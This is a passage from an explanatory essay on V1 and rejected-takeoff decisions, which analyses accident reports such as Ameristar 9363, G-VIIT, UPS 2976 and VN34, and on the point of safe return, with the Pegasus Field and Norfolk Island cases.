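In 35% of cases the second stage alone took two seconds or more. Crews generally noticed the failure quickly, and most of the long delays came between the call and the action.

In *Response time to reject a takeoff* (2018, first published in 2003), Harris and Khan measured how quickly 16 professional pilots responded at several speeds in a simulator. The pilots responded faster as the aircraft sped up, until just before V1, where they became much slower. This is probably because near V1 a pilot must judge both how serious the problem is and whether it is already too late to stop. If so, the decision takes longest at the speeds where the aircraft covers the most runway each second.

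Delays in real accidents were at least as long. For five of them, van Es gives the time from recognising the problem to calling it out, and from the call to the first action. Together these took 0.8, 2.1, 3, 4 and 4 seconds, excluding any time before the crew noticed something wrong. In the earlier example, a crew who took four seconds to respond to a failure one second before V1 would begin stopping three seconds after V1 and leave the runway at about 95 knots.

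Accident records probably overstate the usual delay, because crews who react quickly are less likely to have an accident. In *Assessment of Real Data and Theoretical Issues in Extreme Aviation Environments*, Terrence, Gilson and Hancock (2003) found response times of 1 to 41 seconds in 14 cockpit recordings, but the same caution applies because those emergencies also ended in accidents. Their sample was not limited to takeoffs either, and a crew at cruising altitude often has more time to think.

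In many of the accidents and incidents that the NTSB reviewed, the first officer was flying, and handing control to the captain may have added to the delay. In Boeing's simulator study, however, crews had the least runway left when the first officer both called for the stop and carried it out. Boeing therefore recommended that captains do both. Van Es points out that only six trials tested this, with an experienced Boeing captain playing the first officer. An airline later repeated the tests with real first officers, and the results made Boeing more confident in its advice.

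### Bangs and vibration

Crews rehearse engine failures and have a simple rule for them. The instruments show whether the engine has failed, and the airspeed shows whether the aircraft has passed V1. A bang or a violent shake is harder to assess, because pilots first have to work out what has happened and then judge whether the aircraft can fly. The certification rules offer little guidance on that judgment.

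A burst tyre is particularly confusing. According to the FAA, it can sound like an engine surging, make another loud noise, or go unheard. It can shake the cockpit so hard that the instruments are hard to read. If a nosewheel tyre has failed, the vibration may get worse as the nose rises, because the runway no longer steadies the wheel. A pilot could easily conclude that something more serious is wrong.

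Van Es describes a takeoff from Frankfurt in which a loud bang and severe vibration came shortly after V1. The captain concluded that the aircraft could not fly safely and managed to stop it on the runway. A tyre had failed and thrown pieces through the casing of an engine fan. The captain later said he had never felt such vibration in an aircraft and had not known it was possible.

In another case, at Frankfurt in 1993, a Boeing 747 captain saw two buzzards over the runway just before a bang and a swing to the left. The captain believed the birds had damaged both left engines and rejected the takeoff at 177 knots, above V1. In fact, the bang had come from one engine, which had ingested one bird. The captain steered the aircraft onto soft ground to avoid hitting equipment beyond the runway. A four-engined aircraft that has lost two engines on one side may well be unable to continue, so the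 decision was sensible given what the captain believed.

Full thrust was available in more than three-quarters of the accidents in the FAA's collection. Engine problems and engine warnings were still overrepresented among the stops above V1 that van Es judged wrong. They prompted 23% of all stops above V1 in his earlier period and 18% in the later one, but featured in 50% and 31% of the wrong ones. Part of the reason must be that, under the rule, stopping above V1 for a single failed engine is nearly always a mistake, while other stops include aircraft that really would not lift off. Van Es also found that many of the wrong decisions involved a mixture of signs, such as an engine failure with heavy vibration.

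The NTSB found that tyre failures led to more high-speed rejections than engine problems did, yet simulator sessions almost always used an engine failure at V1. Some sessions also let crews stop with runway to spare even when they performed poorly, which could teach them that stopping is easier than it is. Twenty years later, van Es found that simulator training still often presented rejected takeoffs as engine failures.

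### The weight of hindsight

When analysts judged whether each crew should have stopped, they knew what had failed and had usually seen the wreck. The captain at Frankfurt had only a bang, a swing and two birds to go on. The FAA acknowledges that nobody can be sure what would have happened if a crew had continued, or can see the event as the crew saw it. Van Es adds that most of the pilots sincerely believed they were making the right decision. The figure of about half is therefore better evidence of the share of aircraft that could probably have flown than of the share of crews that decided unreasonably given what they knew.

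The records also leave out most of the crews who continued. Airlines rarely tell outsiders about a tyre that fails near V1 if the aircraft then lands normally. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often crews who hear a bang choose wrongly. Fifty needless stops would be an error rate of 50% if there had been 100 such bangs, but 1% if there had been 5,000.

The FAA found virtually no passenger or cargo flight in which the crew chose to continue the takeoff and the aircraft then could not. This is better evidence for continuing, since a crash after takeoff is hard to miss. But investigators may have classified some of these crashes as fire or loss of control, and a search for decisions about stopping would miss them.

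Stops that ended without an accident can be misleading too. In one case listed by the FAA, the crew rejected a takeoff about 10 knots below V1 because the nosewheel was shaking. The aircraft stopped on the runway, but all four main tyres burst and firefighters had to put out fires at two of them. Because there was no accident, the event does not count against the decision to stop.

Van Es's sample is further limited because it excludes every rejection that began at or below V1, so it includes no crews who followed the rule and still overran. NTSB's *Continental Air Lines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-10-10, N68045* (1979) describes one such overrun at Los Angeles in 1978, in which a DC-10 crew heard a loud bang and rejected the takeoff just before their V1 of 156 knots. At least a quarter of the FAA's 97 overruns were of this kind. The sample is useful for studying why crews reject takeoffs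 after V1, but not for measuring how well V1 protects crews who follow it.

Pilots' voluntary reports capture events that never become accidents. A study of such reports, published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1993), found 94 rejected takeoffs that crews had caused by their own errors, such as starting the takeoff without permission or on the wrong runway. But the reports come only from pilots who chose to write, each usually gives one side of the story, and no investigator checks them.

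### The effect of the training aid

The training aid appeared in 1993 and was meant to reduce these accidents by improving pilots' decisions and their stopping technique. It called for little training, with at least half an hour in the classroom and up to 15 minutes in each of four simulator sessions. The FAA reported at the time that major airlines with takeoff safety training already had significantly fewer unnecessary high-speed rejections, but the overview for managers gave no figures.

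Van Es found that the rate of accidents and serious incidents per takeoff following stops above V1 fell by about 25% between 1980–1993 and 1994–2008. He did not credit the training aid with the whole fall. Engines and tyres had also become more reliable, and newer aircraft suppressed minor warnings during takeoff. All the major US airlines adopted the aid within a few years, but others took up only parts of it, and a brief survey suggested that some European pilots hardly knew it. Comparing airlines that adopted the aid with those that did not would be more informative, but van Es did not do this.

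The fall may also be partly due to chance. Van Es's percentages correspond to 63 events in the first period and 72 in the second, when there were many more takeoffs. With counts that small, a rough 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of 47% to a rise of 5%.

If the training had improved pilots' judgement, the share of wrong decisions should also have fallen. Among the events van Es could classify, it barely changed, from 60% before the training aid to 58% after it. Among all events, it fell from 51% (32 of 63) to 44% (32 of 72), but the share he could not classify rose from 16% to 24%. These figures don't prove that the training failed, because a pilot who learned to continue the takeoff after a bang would no longer appear in the data.

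## Four takeoffs in which the rule or the number failed

For V1 to work, a failure has to become apparent before the aircraft reaches that speed, and the aircraft has to remain able to fly after it. The pilot's actions have to match what the pilot intends, and the aircraft has to reach V1 at roughly the point on the runway that the calculation assumed. In each of four takeoffs since 2017, one of these conditions did not hold.

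### Ameristar 9363: a fault that appeared only after V1

On 8 March 2017, a chartered MD-83 with 116 people on board ran off the end of a runway at Ypsilanti, Michigan, after its captain rejected the takeoff well above V1. The only injury was a minor one to a passenger. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2019) traces the accident to the right elevator, one of two hinged surfaces on the tail that raise the nose. It had jammed in the position that keeps the nose down.

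The captain had about 8,500 hours on the closely related DC-9 and was learning how the MD-83 differed from it. The other pilot was a check airman giving the training. They calculated a V1 of 139 knots and a rotation speed of 142 knots, at which the pilot raises the nose. Because the wind was gusting strongly, they agreed to rotate at a speed about 5 knots higher than usual. The cockpit recording gives the times of the calls.

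| Time | Seconds after the V1 call | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:51:12 | −43 | The check airman tells the captain to begin the takeoff |
| 14:51:55 | 0 | The check airman calls "V1" |
| 14:52:01 | 6 | The check airman calls "rotate" |
| 14:52:05 | 10 | The captain asks what is going on |
| 14:52:08 | 13 | The captain calls "abort" |
| 14:52:23 | 28 | The aircraft leaves the pavement |
| 14:52:37 | 42 | The check airman orders an evacuation |

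At the "rotate" call the captain pulled the control column back, and pulled further when the nose did not rise. The "abort" call came seven seconds after "rotate". The NTSB compared the takeoff with an earlier one and concluded that by the time the captain could tell the nose was not responding, it was too late to stop on the runway. A faster reaction would have reduced the aircraft's speed as it left the runway but would not have prevented the overrun. The aircraft left the pavement at about 100 knots, crossed about 290 metres of grass, hit the airport fence and stopped on a raised road.

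The crew could not have found the fault beforehand with the checks they had. On this type, the control column moves only small tabs on the elevators, and these moved normally when the check airman tested them during taxi. An elevator hanging down on a parked MD-83 does not necessarily indicate a fault, because a light wind can push an undamaged one into that position.

The aircraft had stood for two days beside a hangar a quarter of a mile long. The strongest gust the airport recorded was 55 knots, and the manuals required an inspection only after gusts above 65 knots. But the hangar broke up the wind into turbulence with a strong vertical component, which slammed the elevators up and down until one locked. The 65-knot figure came from a design standard that considered only horizontal gusts.

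In the terms used for the amber light, this takeoff had no earliest safe continuation, because the aircraft could not fly at any speed. No one could have discovered this until after the latest safe stop had passed, because a pilot tests whether the nose will rise by trying to raise it, and that happens at or after V1 by design.

Before departure, the captain had briefed the usual rule that they would continue if an engine failed or caught fire at or after V1. During the stop, the check airman objected, saying "don't abort above V1 like that", and the captain answered that the aircraft was not flying. The captain had not finished training on the MD-83, so he could not yet legally command such a flight, but the check airman left the controls alone and helped with the braking.

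NTSB's *Rejected takeoff and runway excursion at Willow Run Airport, Ypsilanti, Michigan* calls the captain's decision "timely and appropriate". It attributes the survival of those on board to that decision, the check airman's restraint and the grass strip beyond the runway, which the airport had brought up to standard between 2006 and 2009.

The verdict supports the exception for an aircraft that cannot fly, but it shouldn't encourage a captain who has only heard a bang. This captain had better evidence than most of those in the accident counts, because he had pulled the column well past its usual position and the nose had stayed down.

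### G-VIIT: the V1 call as a trigger

On 28 June 2024, the crew of a British Airways Boeing 777 (G-VIIT) with 347 people on board rejected a takeoff at London Gatwick, although nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) describes this as an action slip, an unintended movement in a sequence that the person has practised until it is routine.

The co-pilot was flying, with the left hand on the thrust levers. V1 was 160 knots and the rotation speed was 161. When the aircraft's automatic voice announced V1, the co-pilot should have taken that hand off the levers and raised the nose with the other. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the levers back as the commander called "rotate".

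The co-pilot said this was a mistake and pushed the levers forward again. About two seconds after the first pull, at 162 knots, the co-pilot pulled them back a second time and abandoned the takeoff. The speed peaked at about 167 knots. The aircraft stopped on the runway with about 700 metres left, by Masson's figure. Firefighters put out a fire in the hot brakes on the right side.

Pilots usually take their hand off the thrust levers at V1 to guard against stopping by reflex. At Gatwick this safeguard created the opportunity for the error, because it requires a quick hand movement at the exact speed where the wrong movement does the most harm. One slip is not enough reason to leave the hand there, since without records of the reflex stops the habit has prevented, we can't tell whether it does more harm than good.

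For the next two seconds the co-pilot faced two conflicting rules. The aircraft was past V1, so the takeoff should continue. But he had already begun to stop, and under the FAA's guide, pilots should not reverse a stop once they have started it. He told investigators that he worried about adding thrust again so far along the runway without knowing how much performance the aircraft had lost through the interruption. He said that in another situation he might have continued with maximum thrust.

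Continuing the takeoff would probably have worked. Both engines were running, the aircraft was about 20 tonnes below its maximum takeoff weight, and at 162 knots it was already fast enough to rotate. The crew had also chosen reduced thrust, so more was available. The AAIB points out that the performance calculations allow for a takeoff on one engine after V1, but it did not work out what would have happened, and the co-pilot had no means of doing so.

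The two-second hesitation used up about 150 metres of runway, because at 160 knots with an 11-knot headwind the aircraft was covering about 77 metres of ground every second. The runway at Gatwick had that much to spare. With the same hesitation, the example aircraft, which had a margin of 6 metres on its 2,500-metre runway, would have gone off the end at about 57 knots.

Investigators found no reason for the slip. The co-pilot felt well rested, had not recently changed seats or aircraft type, and had not been practising rejected takeoffs. He had last flown two weeks earlier, before going on leave. Four days before the incident, the airline had sent its pilots a notice about slips with cockpit controls. It advised them to pause, think about the action they needed and then do it methodically, which suits moving a flap lever better than a movement that must happen at V1.

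The AAIB suggests that pilots mentally rehearse the routine takeoff as well as the emergencies, especially after time off. Research generally supports mental practice. The airline was cautious about publicising particular slips because industry experience suggested that talking about a wrong selection can make crews more likely to repeat it.

### UPS 2976: continuing with an aircraft that could not climb

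UPS flight 2976, a three-engined MD-11 freighter bound for Honolulu, crashed just after takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. The NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff*, updated on 14 January 2026, reports that the crash killed the three crew members and 11 people on the ground, and injured 23 others on the ground.

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the takeoff run was uneventful until the first officer raised the nose. Shortly afterwards, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing, tore away. Airport cameras recorded the burning engine passing over the fuselage while another fire burned where the pylon had been. The aircraft climbed no higher than about 30 feet, according to its radio altimeter. It cleared the blast fence beyond the runway, but its left wheels struck the roof of a warehouse at the edge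 of the airport. It then hit a storage yard and two more buildings, one of them a petroleum recycling plant.

The certified calculation behind the rule of continuing after V1 assumes that the failed engine stops producing thrust but stays on the wing, so it does not cover a missing engine combined with a damaged wing and a fire. An MD-11 that has lost only the thrust of one engine should still climb, so something else must have kept this one from climbing, and the NTSB has not yet said what.

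This does not mean the crew should have stopped. The engine came off when the nose was already rising and the aircraft was going too fast to have much chance of stopping on the runway. Fuelled for Honolulu and with its wing on fire, it would have run off the end towards the same fence and warehouse. Fewer people might have died, or just as many, and the preliminary findings are not enough to tell which. The crew may not have known that the engine had come off rather than failed.

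The crew probably had no choice, so the crash is not quite an exception to the FAA's finding that virtually no crew chose to continue in an aircraft that could not fly. The preliminary report lists American Airlines 191 as a similar event. That aircraft, a DC-10, lost its left engine and pylon during rotation at Chicago in 1979, climbed to about 325 feet and rolled over. All 271 people on board and two on the ground died.

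The most important mark at Louisville may have been an inspection interval. Investigators found fatigue cracks in the lugs, the metal eyes that attach the rear of the engine pylon to the wing. A special inspection of those lugs was due at 29,200 flights, but the aircraft had made only 21,043. Mechanics had last given the mount a detailed visual inspection in October 2021. Four days after the crash, US regulators grounded the MD-11 until operators had inspected each aircraft, and they soon extended the order to the DC-10.

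### VN34: brakes on during the takeoff

On 15 August 2026 a Boeing 787-9, operating as Vietnam Airlines flight VN34 to Hanoi, used all 4,000 metres of a runway at Munich and lifted off from the grass beyond it. *Boeing 787 bremste beim Start* (Hochwarth, 2026) gives the aircraft's weight as about 241 tonnes, and RTL's *Die Beinahe-Katastrophe von München* (2026) reports that it went about 240 metres past the end of the runway.

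Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) published an interim report on 28 September. The aircraft's recorders show pressure on the brake pedals during the takeoff run. Both pedals at the left seat first moved three seconds after the crew engaged the takeoff mode, and the recorder registered further inputs later in the run (Haße, 2026, *BFU-Zwischenbericht*). A 64-year-old captain was flying from that seat, and the captain responsible for the flight sat behind in the cockpit's spare seat.

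During rotation the tail struck the ground and some runway lights, causing substantial damage, according to Orient Aviation's *Investigators found brakes activated in Vietnam Airlines Munich incident* (2026). The crew declared an emergency, dumped fuel and returned to Munich with all 287 people on board.

The crew's account, which Vietnam's aviation authority relayed in August, mentions a loss of acceleration. GNA's *Troubled take-off of Vietnam Airlines jet in Munich detailed in report* (2026) reports that the aircraft stopped accelerating for about two seconds roughly halfway along the runway. It then accelerated to the "critical speed" for takeoff, apparently V1, before slowing again. Too little runway was left to stop, so the pilot pushed the thrust levers to maximum and raised the nose.

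That account places V1 somewhere in the second half of the runway, more than about 2,000 metres from the start, but is not precise enough to narrow the distance further. Two seconds without acceleration would use up only 150 metres even at 75 m/s, so they do not explain the whole problem. The later loss of speed and the earlier brake inputs probably used up much more.

The BFU's investigation has not yet established why the captain's pedals moved, Hochwarth reports. Pilots steer with the same pedals at high speed and brake by pressing the upper part, so a pilot whose feet rest too high could brake unintentionally. A deliberate input or a fault is harder to reconcile with the crew then trying to continue the takeoff. Investigators do not have the cockpit voice recording of the takeoff, because later sound overwrote it, according to RTL.

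### A speed that stands for a distance

Pilots treat V1 as the last speed from which they can stop, but stopping also depends on how much runway is left. V1 indicates the remaining runway only if the aircraft accelerates at the expected rate. At Munich it did not, so reaching V1 no longer meant that the crew had the stopping distance the calculation had allowed for.

The example aircraft shows how large the error can be. It should accelerate at 2 m/s² and reach its V1 of 75 m/s after 1,406 metres. Suppose that dragging brakes reduce the acceleration to 1.5 m/s². The crew see nothing unusual on the airspeed indicator except that the needle moves more slowly, and they begin to stop exactly at V1. The distance needed is

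75²/(2 × 1.5) + (75 × 2) + 75²/(2 × 3) ≈ 1,875 + 150 + 938 = 2,963 m.

On a 2,500-metre runway, the aircraft crosses the end at 102 knots and overruns by about 460 metres, even though the crew have followed the rule exactly.

With the weaker acceleration, they could have stopped from at most about 69 m/s. Between 69 and 75 m/s, which now takes about four seconds, stopping is unsafe although V1 still indicates that it is safe. They can continue with both engines, because the aircraft reaches its lift-off speed of 83 m/s after about 2,300 metres. But if an engine fails at any point after 69 m/s, they are in a dilemma zone that the calculation had ruled out, where they can neither stop in time nor reach 35 feet by the end of the runway.

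If the crew's account of VN34 is right, the aircraft passed V1 and then slowed. An aircraft that drops back below V1 may seem to have regained the option of stopping, even though it has used more runway in the meantime. A fixed point on the ground doesn't have this problem, because slowing down can't put the aircraft back before it.

Wind can also change the distance needed to stop from V1, because V1 is a speed through the air. If the example crew expect calm air but have a 5 m/s tailwind, they reach V1 while moving at 80 m/s over the ground. Stopping from there takes 2,827 metres.

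### V1 calculated from the wrong data

An aircraft can accelerate normally and still have the wrong V1 if the crew or their computer used the wrong figures to calculate it. In September 2023, two aircraft took off from Melbourne with far less runway than they needed. The airport had temporarily shortened runway 34 by 1,568 metres while workers resurfaced its far end. A Malaysia Airlines Airbus A330 took off past the temporary end on 7 September, and a Bamboo Airways Boeing 787 did the same on 18 September. *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), places both lift-offs inside the 450-metre safety zone between the shortened runway and the works.

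The recorded airport broadcast included the reduced takeoff length of 2,089 metres. Both Malaysia Airlines pilots told the ATSB that they had listened to it and written down the key points. An aircraft whose takeoff was planned for the normal runway length of 3,657 metres would be expected to lift off beyond the temporary end, especially as crews often use less thrust when they believe they have runway to spare.

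No engine failed on either flight, so nobody had to use V1. If the example aircraft had started its takeoff with 2,089 metres of runway and the V1 calculated for 2,500, and had begun to stop at that speed, it would have crossed the temporary end at about 96 knots. Assuming the same grip on the surface beyond, it would have stopped 405 metres past that end, 45 metres short of the workers' side of such a safety zone. The right V1 for the shortened runway would have been no higher than about 68 m/s.

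A wrong starting point has the same effect. If a crew calculate for the full runway but enter it from a taxiway 500 metres along, they have 500 metres less than they calculated for, and the speeds on their card still look normal.

Wrong weights do more damage because they change several things at once. If the example aircraft is 25% heavier than the figure the crew entered, the same thrust accelerates it at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2. If the brakes still slow it at 3 m/s², a stop from 75 m/s takes about 2,850 metres. The speed needed to lift off rises with the square root of the weight, from 83 to about 93 m/s, and the aircraft would need roughly 2,700 metres to reach it with both engines working. On a 2,500-metre runway, the crew could neither stop nor take off once they reached V1. A second person checking the weight at the gate could have saved them, as could noticing early in the run that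 the aircraft was slow.

### Comparing the actual with the expected acceleration

An aircraft's computers could compare its acceleration, which they already measure, with the acceleration expected for the weight, thrust and runway the crew have entered. NASA tested cockpit displays based on this comparison in the 1980s, and Airbus has since developed a takeoff monitoring function for some of its airliners.

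An earlier comparison leaves more runway for stopping. At 2 m/s² the example aircraft reaches 80 knots after about 21 seconds and 420 metres. At 1.5 m/s² it takes 27 seconds and 565 metres. A computer could easily detect that six-second difference, and pilots already call out 80 knots. A crew who began to stop at that speed, even with the weaker acceleration, would come to rest after about 930 metres, with more than 1,500 metres of runway left.

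The system needs a threshold, and even small shortfalls matter when the aircraft is as heavy as the runway permits. The figures below are for the example aircraft when the crew begin to stop exactly at V1.

| Acceleration below expected | Distance past the runway end | Speed at the runway end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68 m | 39 knots |
| 10% | 150 m | 58 knots |
| 15% | 242 m | 74 knots |
| 25% | 463 m | 102 knots |

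Acceleration also varies between normal takeoffs. A 1% uphill slope reduces it by about 0.1 m/s², or 5% of the expected figure here, and puddles or a slightly wrong cargo weight can add to the shortfall. A 5% alarm threshold would produce many false alarms unless the computer accounted for the slope, while a 15% threshold would miss a shortfall that leads to an overrun at 74 knots. Most takeoffs have enough spare runway to make up for the shortfall, so an alarm based on the predicted stopping point would be more useful than one based on a fixed percentage.

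False alarms are the main objection to such systems, because they could cause the high-speed stops that airlines have spent decades discouraging. The FAA's totals are about 2,860 rejections above 120 knots in about 429 million takeoffs, or roughly one in 150,000. If a monitor gave one false alarm above 120 knots in every 150,000 takeoffs, and crews obeyed it, the number of such stops would roughly double. At the earlier overrun rate of 3.4%, that would have added about 97 overruns over the period.

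The possible gain looks small beside that. About 15% of the FAA's 97 overruns, or roughly 15, began with mistakes before departure, and only some of those mistakes would have shown up as slow acceleration. Even if a monitor prevented all 15, it would cause as many overruns as it prevented if it gave a false high-speed alarm about once in a million takeoffs. This estimate is pessimistic, because a stop for a false alarm would usually begin below V1 in a sound aircraft and so should overrun less often, and because the count leaves out crews with wrong data who continued and crashed.

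Designers can avoid most of the problem by silencing the alarm at high speed. Up to 80 or 100 knots, a needless stop does little harm beyond lost time and hot brakes. But a check made only at low speed misses trouble that starts later. On VN34, the brake inputs began within seconds, but the crew described losing speed near the middle of the runway and again after V1. A low-speed check would have caught the problem only if the first inputs had slowed the aircraft enough.

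Above that speed, a monitor could prompt the crew to add thrust. Many takeoffs, including G-VIIT's, use less than full thrust, and increasing it to full shortens the rest of the run without committing the crew to a stop. The prompt would not help if the aircraft were already at full thrust or the pilot were still pressing the brakes.

Comparing actual with planned acceleration would not have caught the mistake at Melbourne if the aircraft was gaining speed as planned. The computer would also have needed the aircraft's position and the location of the runway's end that night. A permanent map of the airport would have shown the runway as 1,568 metres longer than it was that night.

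## The point of safe return on flights to Antarctica and remote islands

On a long flight over sea or ice, limited fuel may commit a crew to landing at their destination more than an hour before they get there. The point of safe return, as New Zealand's air force calls it, is the last point from which the aircraft can still get home with its fuel reserves intact. It is the original "point of no return", and many pilots also use the idea for a diversion to a third airfield.

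### Calculating the point

Let E be the aircraft's usable endurance, meaning the hours it can fly without touching its reserve fuel. Let O be its speed over the ground on the way out and H its speed on the way home. If the crew turn back after t hours, they are O × t from their departure airfield and need O × t / H hours to return. At the limit, the two flights together use up the endurance:

t + (O × t / H) = E, so t = E × H / (O + H).

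Suppose an aircraft has 10 hours of usable endurance and cruises at 480 knots, with a 30-knot headwind on the way out. It covers the ground at 450 knots outbound and 510 knots homeward, so the point comes after

10 × 510 / (450 + 510) ≈ 5.3 hours,

about 2,390 nautical miles (4,430 km) out. The flight home takes the other 4.7 hours.

If one of the 10 hours of fuel has to stay in reserve, the point comes after 4.8 hours, at about 2,150 miles. An hour of fuel moves the point by about half an hour, because the aircraft has to fly any extra distance both out and back.

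A steady wind hardly changes the distance to the point of safe return, since it helps in one direction and hinders in the other. In still air the point would be at 2,400 miles, only 10 miles further. A change in the wind matters more. If the crew turn back at 5.3 hours and meet a 30-knot headwind instead of the tailwind they expected, the flight home takes 5.3 hours and uses nearly 40 minutes of their reserve. If they had known about the headwind, they would have put the point at 5 hours and 2,250 miles.

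The formula also assumes that the aircraft burns fuel at the same rate both ways. If the cabin loses pressure, the crew must descend to an altitude where people can breathe, and jets use more fuel per mile there. If the aircraft returns at 350 knots and burns 50% more fuel per hour, the point of safe return comes after only 3.4 hours. Crews therefore calculate separate points for a normal return and for a return after a failure.

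### Fog at Pegasus Field

On 7 October 2013, a New Zealand air force Boeing 757 left Christchurch at 09:57 with 130 people on board. It was bound for Pegasus Field, an ice runway near the US McMurdo Station in Antarctica, and could not carry enough fuel to fly there and back. *RNZAF Boeing 757, NZ7571, landing below published minima* (2014), by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, gives two points of safe return for the flight. After 12:44 the aircraft could no longer get back to Christchurch if it lost cabin pressure and had to fly low, and after 13:25 it could not get back at all. The crew expected to arrive at Pegasus Field at 14:37.

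To pass the first point, the crew needed a forecast that met limits including visibility of at least 8 km and no cloud layer below 2,000 feet covering more than half the sky. The latest observations also had to be trending towards the forecast conditions. At 12:16 the crew received a forecast of unrestricted visibility and scattered cloud at 300 feet. This met the limits because scattered cloud covers no more than half the sky.

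The crew were still uneasy, because several reports had mentioned fog in the distance. They phoned forecasters at McMurdo and in South Carolina, who told them the fog was shallow and moving away. They never received a report of increasing cloud issued at 12:25, but they did receive a similar one at 12:57, when they could still have turned back at normal altitude. They called McMurdo again, and staff there said the fog was more than 5 km away and the sky over the runway was clear.

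At 13:32, seven minutes after the second point, observers reported that cloud at 300 feet covered more than half the sky. The crew did not receive the report until 13:45, but even immediate delivery would have been too late.

The published procedure allowed a descent to 360 feet without sight of the runway. On the first approach the crew went down to 410 feet, saw nothing and climbed away. They circled for nearly two hours, hoping the fog would clear, but it thickened. On the second approach they descended to 100 feet, and as they climbed away one pilot glimpsed markers about 15 metres to the right. Photographs from a flight four days earlier confirmed that these marked the runway's centreline. The crew moved their third approach 15 metres to the right, saw the lights at about 110 feet and landed safely at 16:55, in visibility of about 300 metres. They had fuel for one more attempt. The fog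 began to clear an hour and a half later.

TAIC concluded that the crew were justified in continuing past the point of safe return and, once committed, in descending below the published minimum. It faulted the air force's risk assessment, including the weather limits, which did not account for fog or scattered cloud below the main cloud base. The air force had required a cloud base of 5,000 feet for its first trial flights with the 757 and later relaxed this to 2,000 feet. The stricter limit would probably have made no difference, because every cloud layer in the 12:16 forecast was scattered.

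The air force had judged such a deterioration unlikely, and its records supported that. In about 650 flights since 1965, the weather had deteriorated after the point of safe return only twice before. But in one of those cases, in 2002, a crew continued on a good forecast despite fog 10 km away, and visibility at the airfield fell to 400 metres within an hour.

Both earlier flights used the Hercules, a transport aircraft that can land on rough ground and had more airfields to choose from. The 757 has engines slung low under its wings and had no other airfield to divert to. The air force had first used it at the start of the Antarctic season only four days before this flight. At McMurdo, the cloud base is below 300 metres or the visibility below 5.6 km for 8.5% of the time in October, compared with 1% in February.

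TAIC's *Recommendation 024/14* asked the air force to review the risk assessment with these factors in mind. By then the air force had changed its weather rule. Crews must now consider any fog or cloud below the limit and satisfy themselves that it will not spread. The NZ Herald quoted the air force chief as saying the findings confirmed that the air force's procedures were "robust and appropriate". That description fits the crew's training and conduct, but it hardly fits the old weather rule.

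### The ditching off Norfolk Island

On 18 November 2009, a Westwind jet on an air ambulance flight from Samoa ditched at night near Norfolk Island, an Australian island in the Pacific. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published a report in 2012, then reopened the inquiry after a Senate committee and a Canadian review criticised its work. Its second report, *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching* (2017), reconstructs the flight in much more detail.

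The captain left with about 7,200 lb of fuel, although the tanks could hold 8,700 lb. No rule required this type of flight to carry enough fuel to reach another airfield. The forecast was good, with scattered cloud at 2,000 feet. The captain had not obtained a forecast of the high-level winds and assumed a headwind of 50 knots, but the headwind rose to about 95 knots.

The ATSB calculated that the crew could divert to Noumea in New Caledonia until 08:44 UTC, and to Nadi in Fiji until 09:00. To land at Norfolk Island, they needed a cloud ceiling of about 484 feet. The ceiling is the height of the lowest cloud layer that covers more than half the sky.

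| Time (UTC) | Report or forecast for Norfolk Island | What reached the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Ceiling 1,100 feet | The captain received it at 08:02 |
| 08:03 | New forecast: ceiling 1,000 feet | Nobody passed it on |
| 08:30 | Ceiling 300 feet, too low to land | Nobody passed it on |
| 09:02 | Ceiling 1,100 feet, scattered cloud at 500 feet | The crew received it at 09:05 |
| 09:28 | Ceiling 300 feet | The island's radio operator told them at once |

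Air traffic staff in Fiji and New Zealand should have passed on the 08:30 report, but the crew were also responsible for asking. From 08:48 to 09:01 they were busy with the route and fuel for their next flight, to Melbourne. The captain asked for the weather at 09:04, after the first officer reminded him to get the winds for landing. If he had asked before 08:56, the crew would have received the 08:30 report, and the ATSB believes they would probably have diverted.

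The captain had no set time by which to ask. The simple formula works only for a return along the same route, and both Noumea and Nadi lay to one side of the route. Calculating the point for an airfield off the route is slow, because the distance to the airfield and the wind on the way there change as the aircraft moves. The captain instead checked now and then whether he could still divert from his current position. A crew using this method can pass the point between two checks without noticing. The cockpit recording, which covers the flight from 08:22, contains no discussion of the point.

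Some of the company's pilots used a chart that could have helped. It showed the fuel they expected to have at each stage of a flight and the fuel they would need to divert from there, as two lines that crossed at the point of no return. The company had introduced these charts years earlier, but most of its Westwind pilots, including this captain, had not learned to use them.

The captain had also come to believe that the island's automatic weather station usually overstated cloud, because on the way out the night before it had reported worse cloud than the crew met on their approach. The 09:02 report therefore did not worry him much.

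The crew could still have diverted when they received that report. The calculated point left the fuel reserves unused, so for some time after passing it the aircraft could still reach another airfield by drawing on them. By the captain's method, diverting to Noumea at 09:07 would have used 180 lb of the required reserves, which included a fixed 600 lb. The ATSB says that the crew should have reviewed their situation then and considered an emergency diversion. They continued, made four unsuccessful approaches and ditched at about 10:26. All six people on board escaped, two with serious injuries, and a boat rescued them 85 minutes later.

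Full tanks would probably have given the crew another chance to divert to Noumea. At 09:29, just after the crew learned of the 300-foot ceiling, the aircraft was 420 lb short of the fuel it needed to divert, by the same method. The 1,500 lb that the captain had not loaded should have more than covered the shortfall. But the crew would have had to divert without trying to land, because even full tanks did not hold enough fuel for an approach followed by a diversion.

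### A sound calculation and a wrong forecast

Unlike the calculation for V1, which covers both stopping and continuing, the calculation for the point of safe return covers only the flight home. The safety of continuing depends on weather the crew will not reach for an hour or more.

There is no sign that the fuel calculation for the Antarctic flight was wrong. The 757 could have returned to Christchurch from the point of safe return, as the crew had worked out. But if fog is the specified failure, the flight had no earliest safe continuation, because the aircraft had no other usable runway. From 13:25 until it landed three and a half hours later, it was in the equivalent of the driver's dilemma zone.

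Crews rarely discover this danger from experience, because forecasts of good weather are nearly always right. The ATSB compared forecasts for Norfolk Island with the actual weather from 2009 to 2014 and found that the weather was too poor for landing, despite a good forecast, for about 5.5 hours a year, or 0.06% of the time. A pilot could fly there for decades without encountering this. Yet in 2009, forecasters failed to predict 29% of the 52 spells of weather too poor for landing.

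### A fresh check and a margin for error

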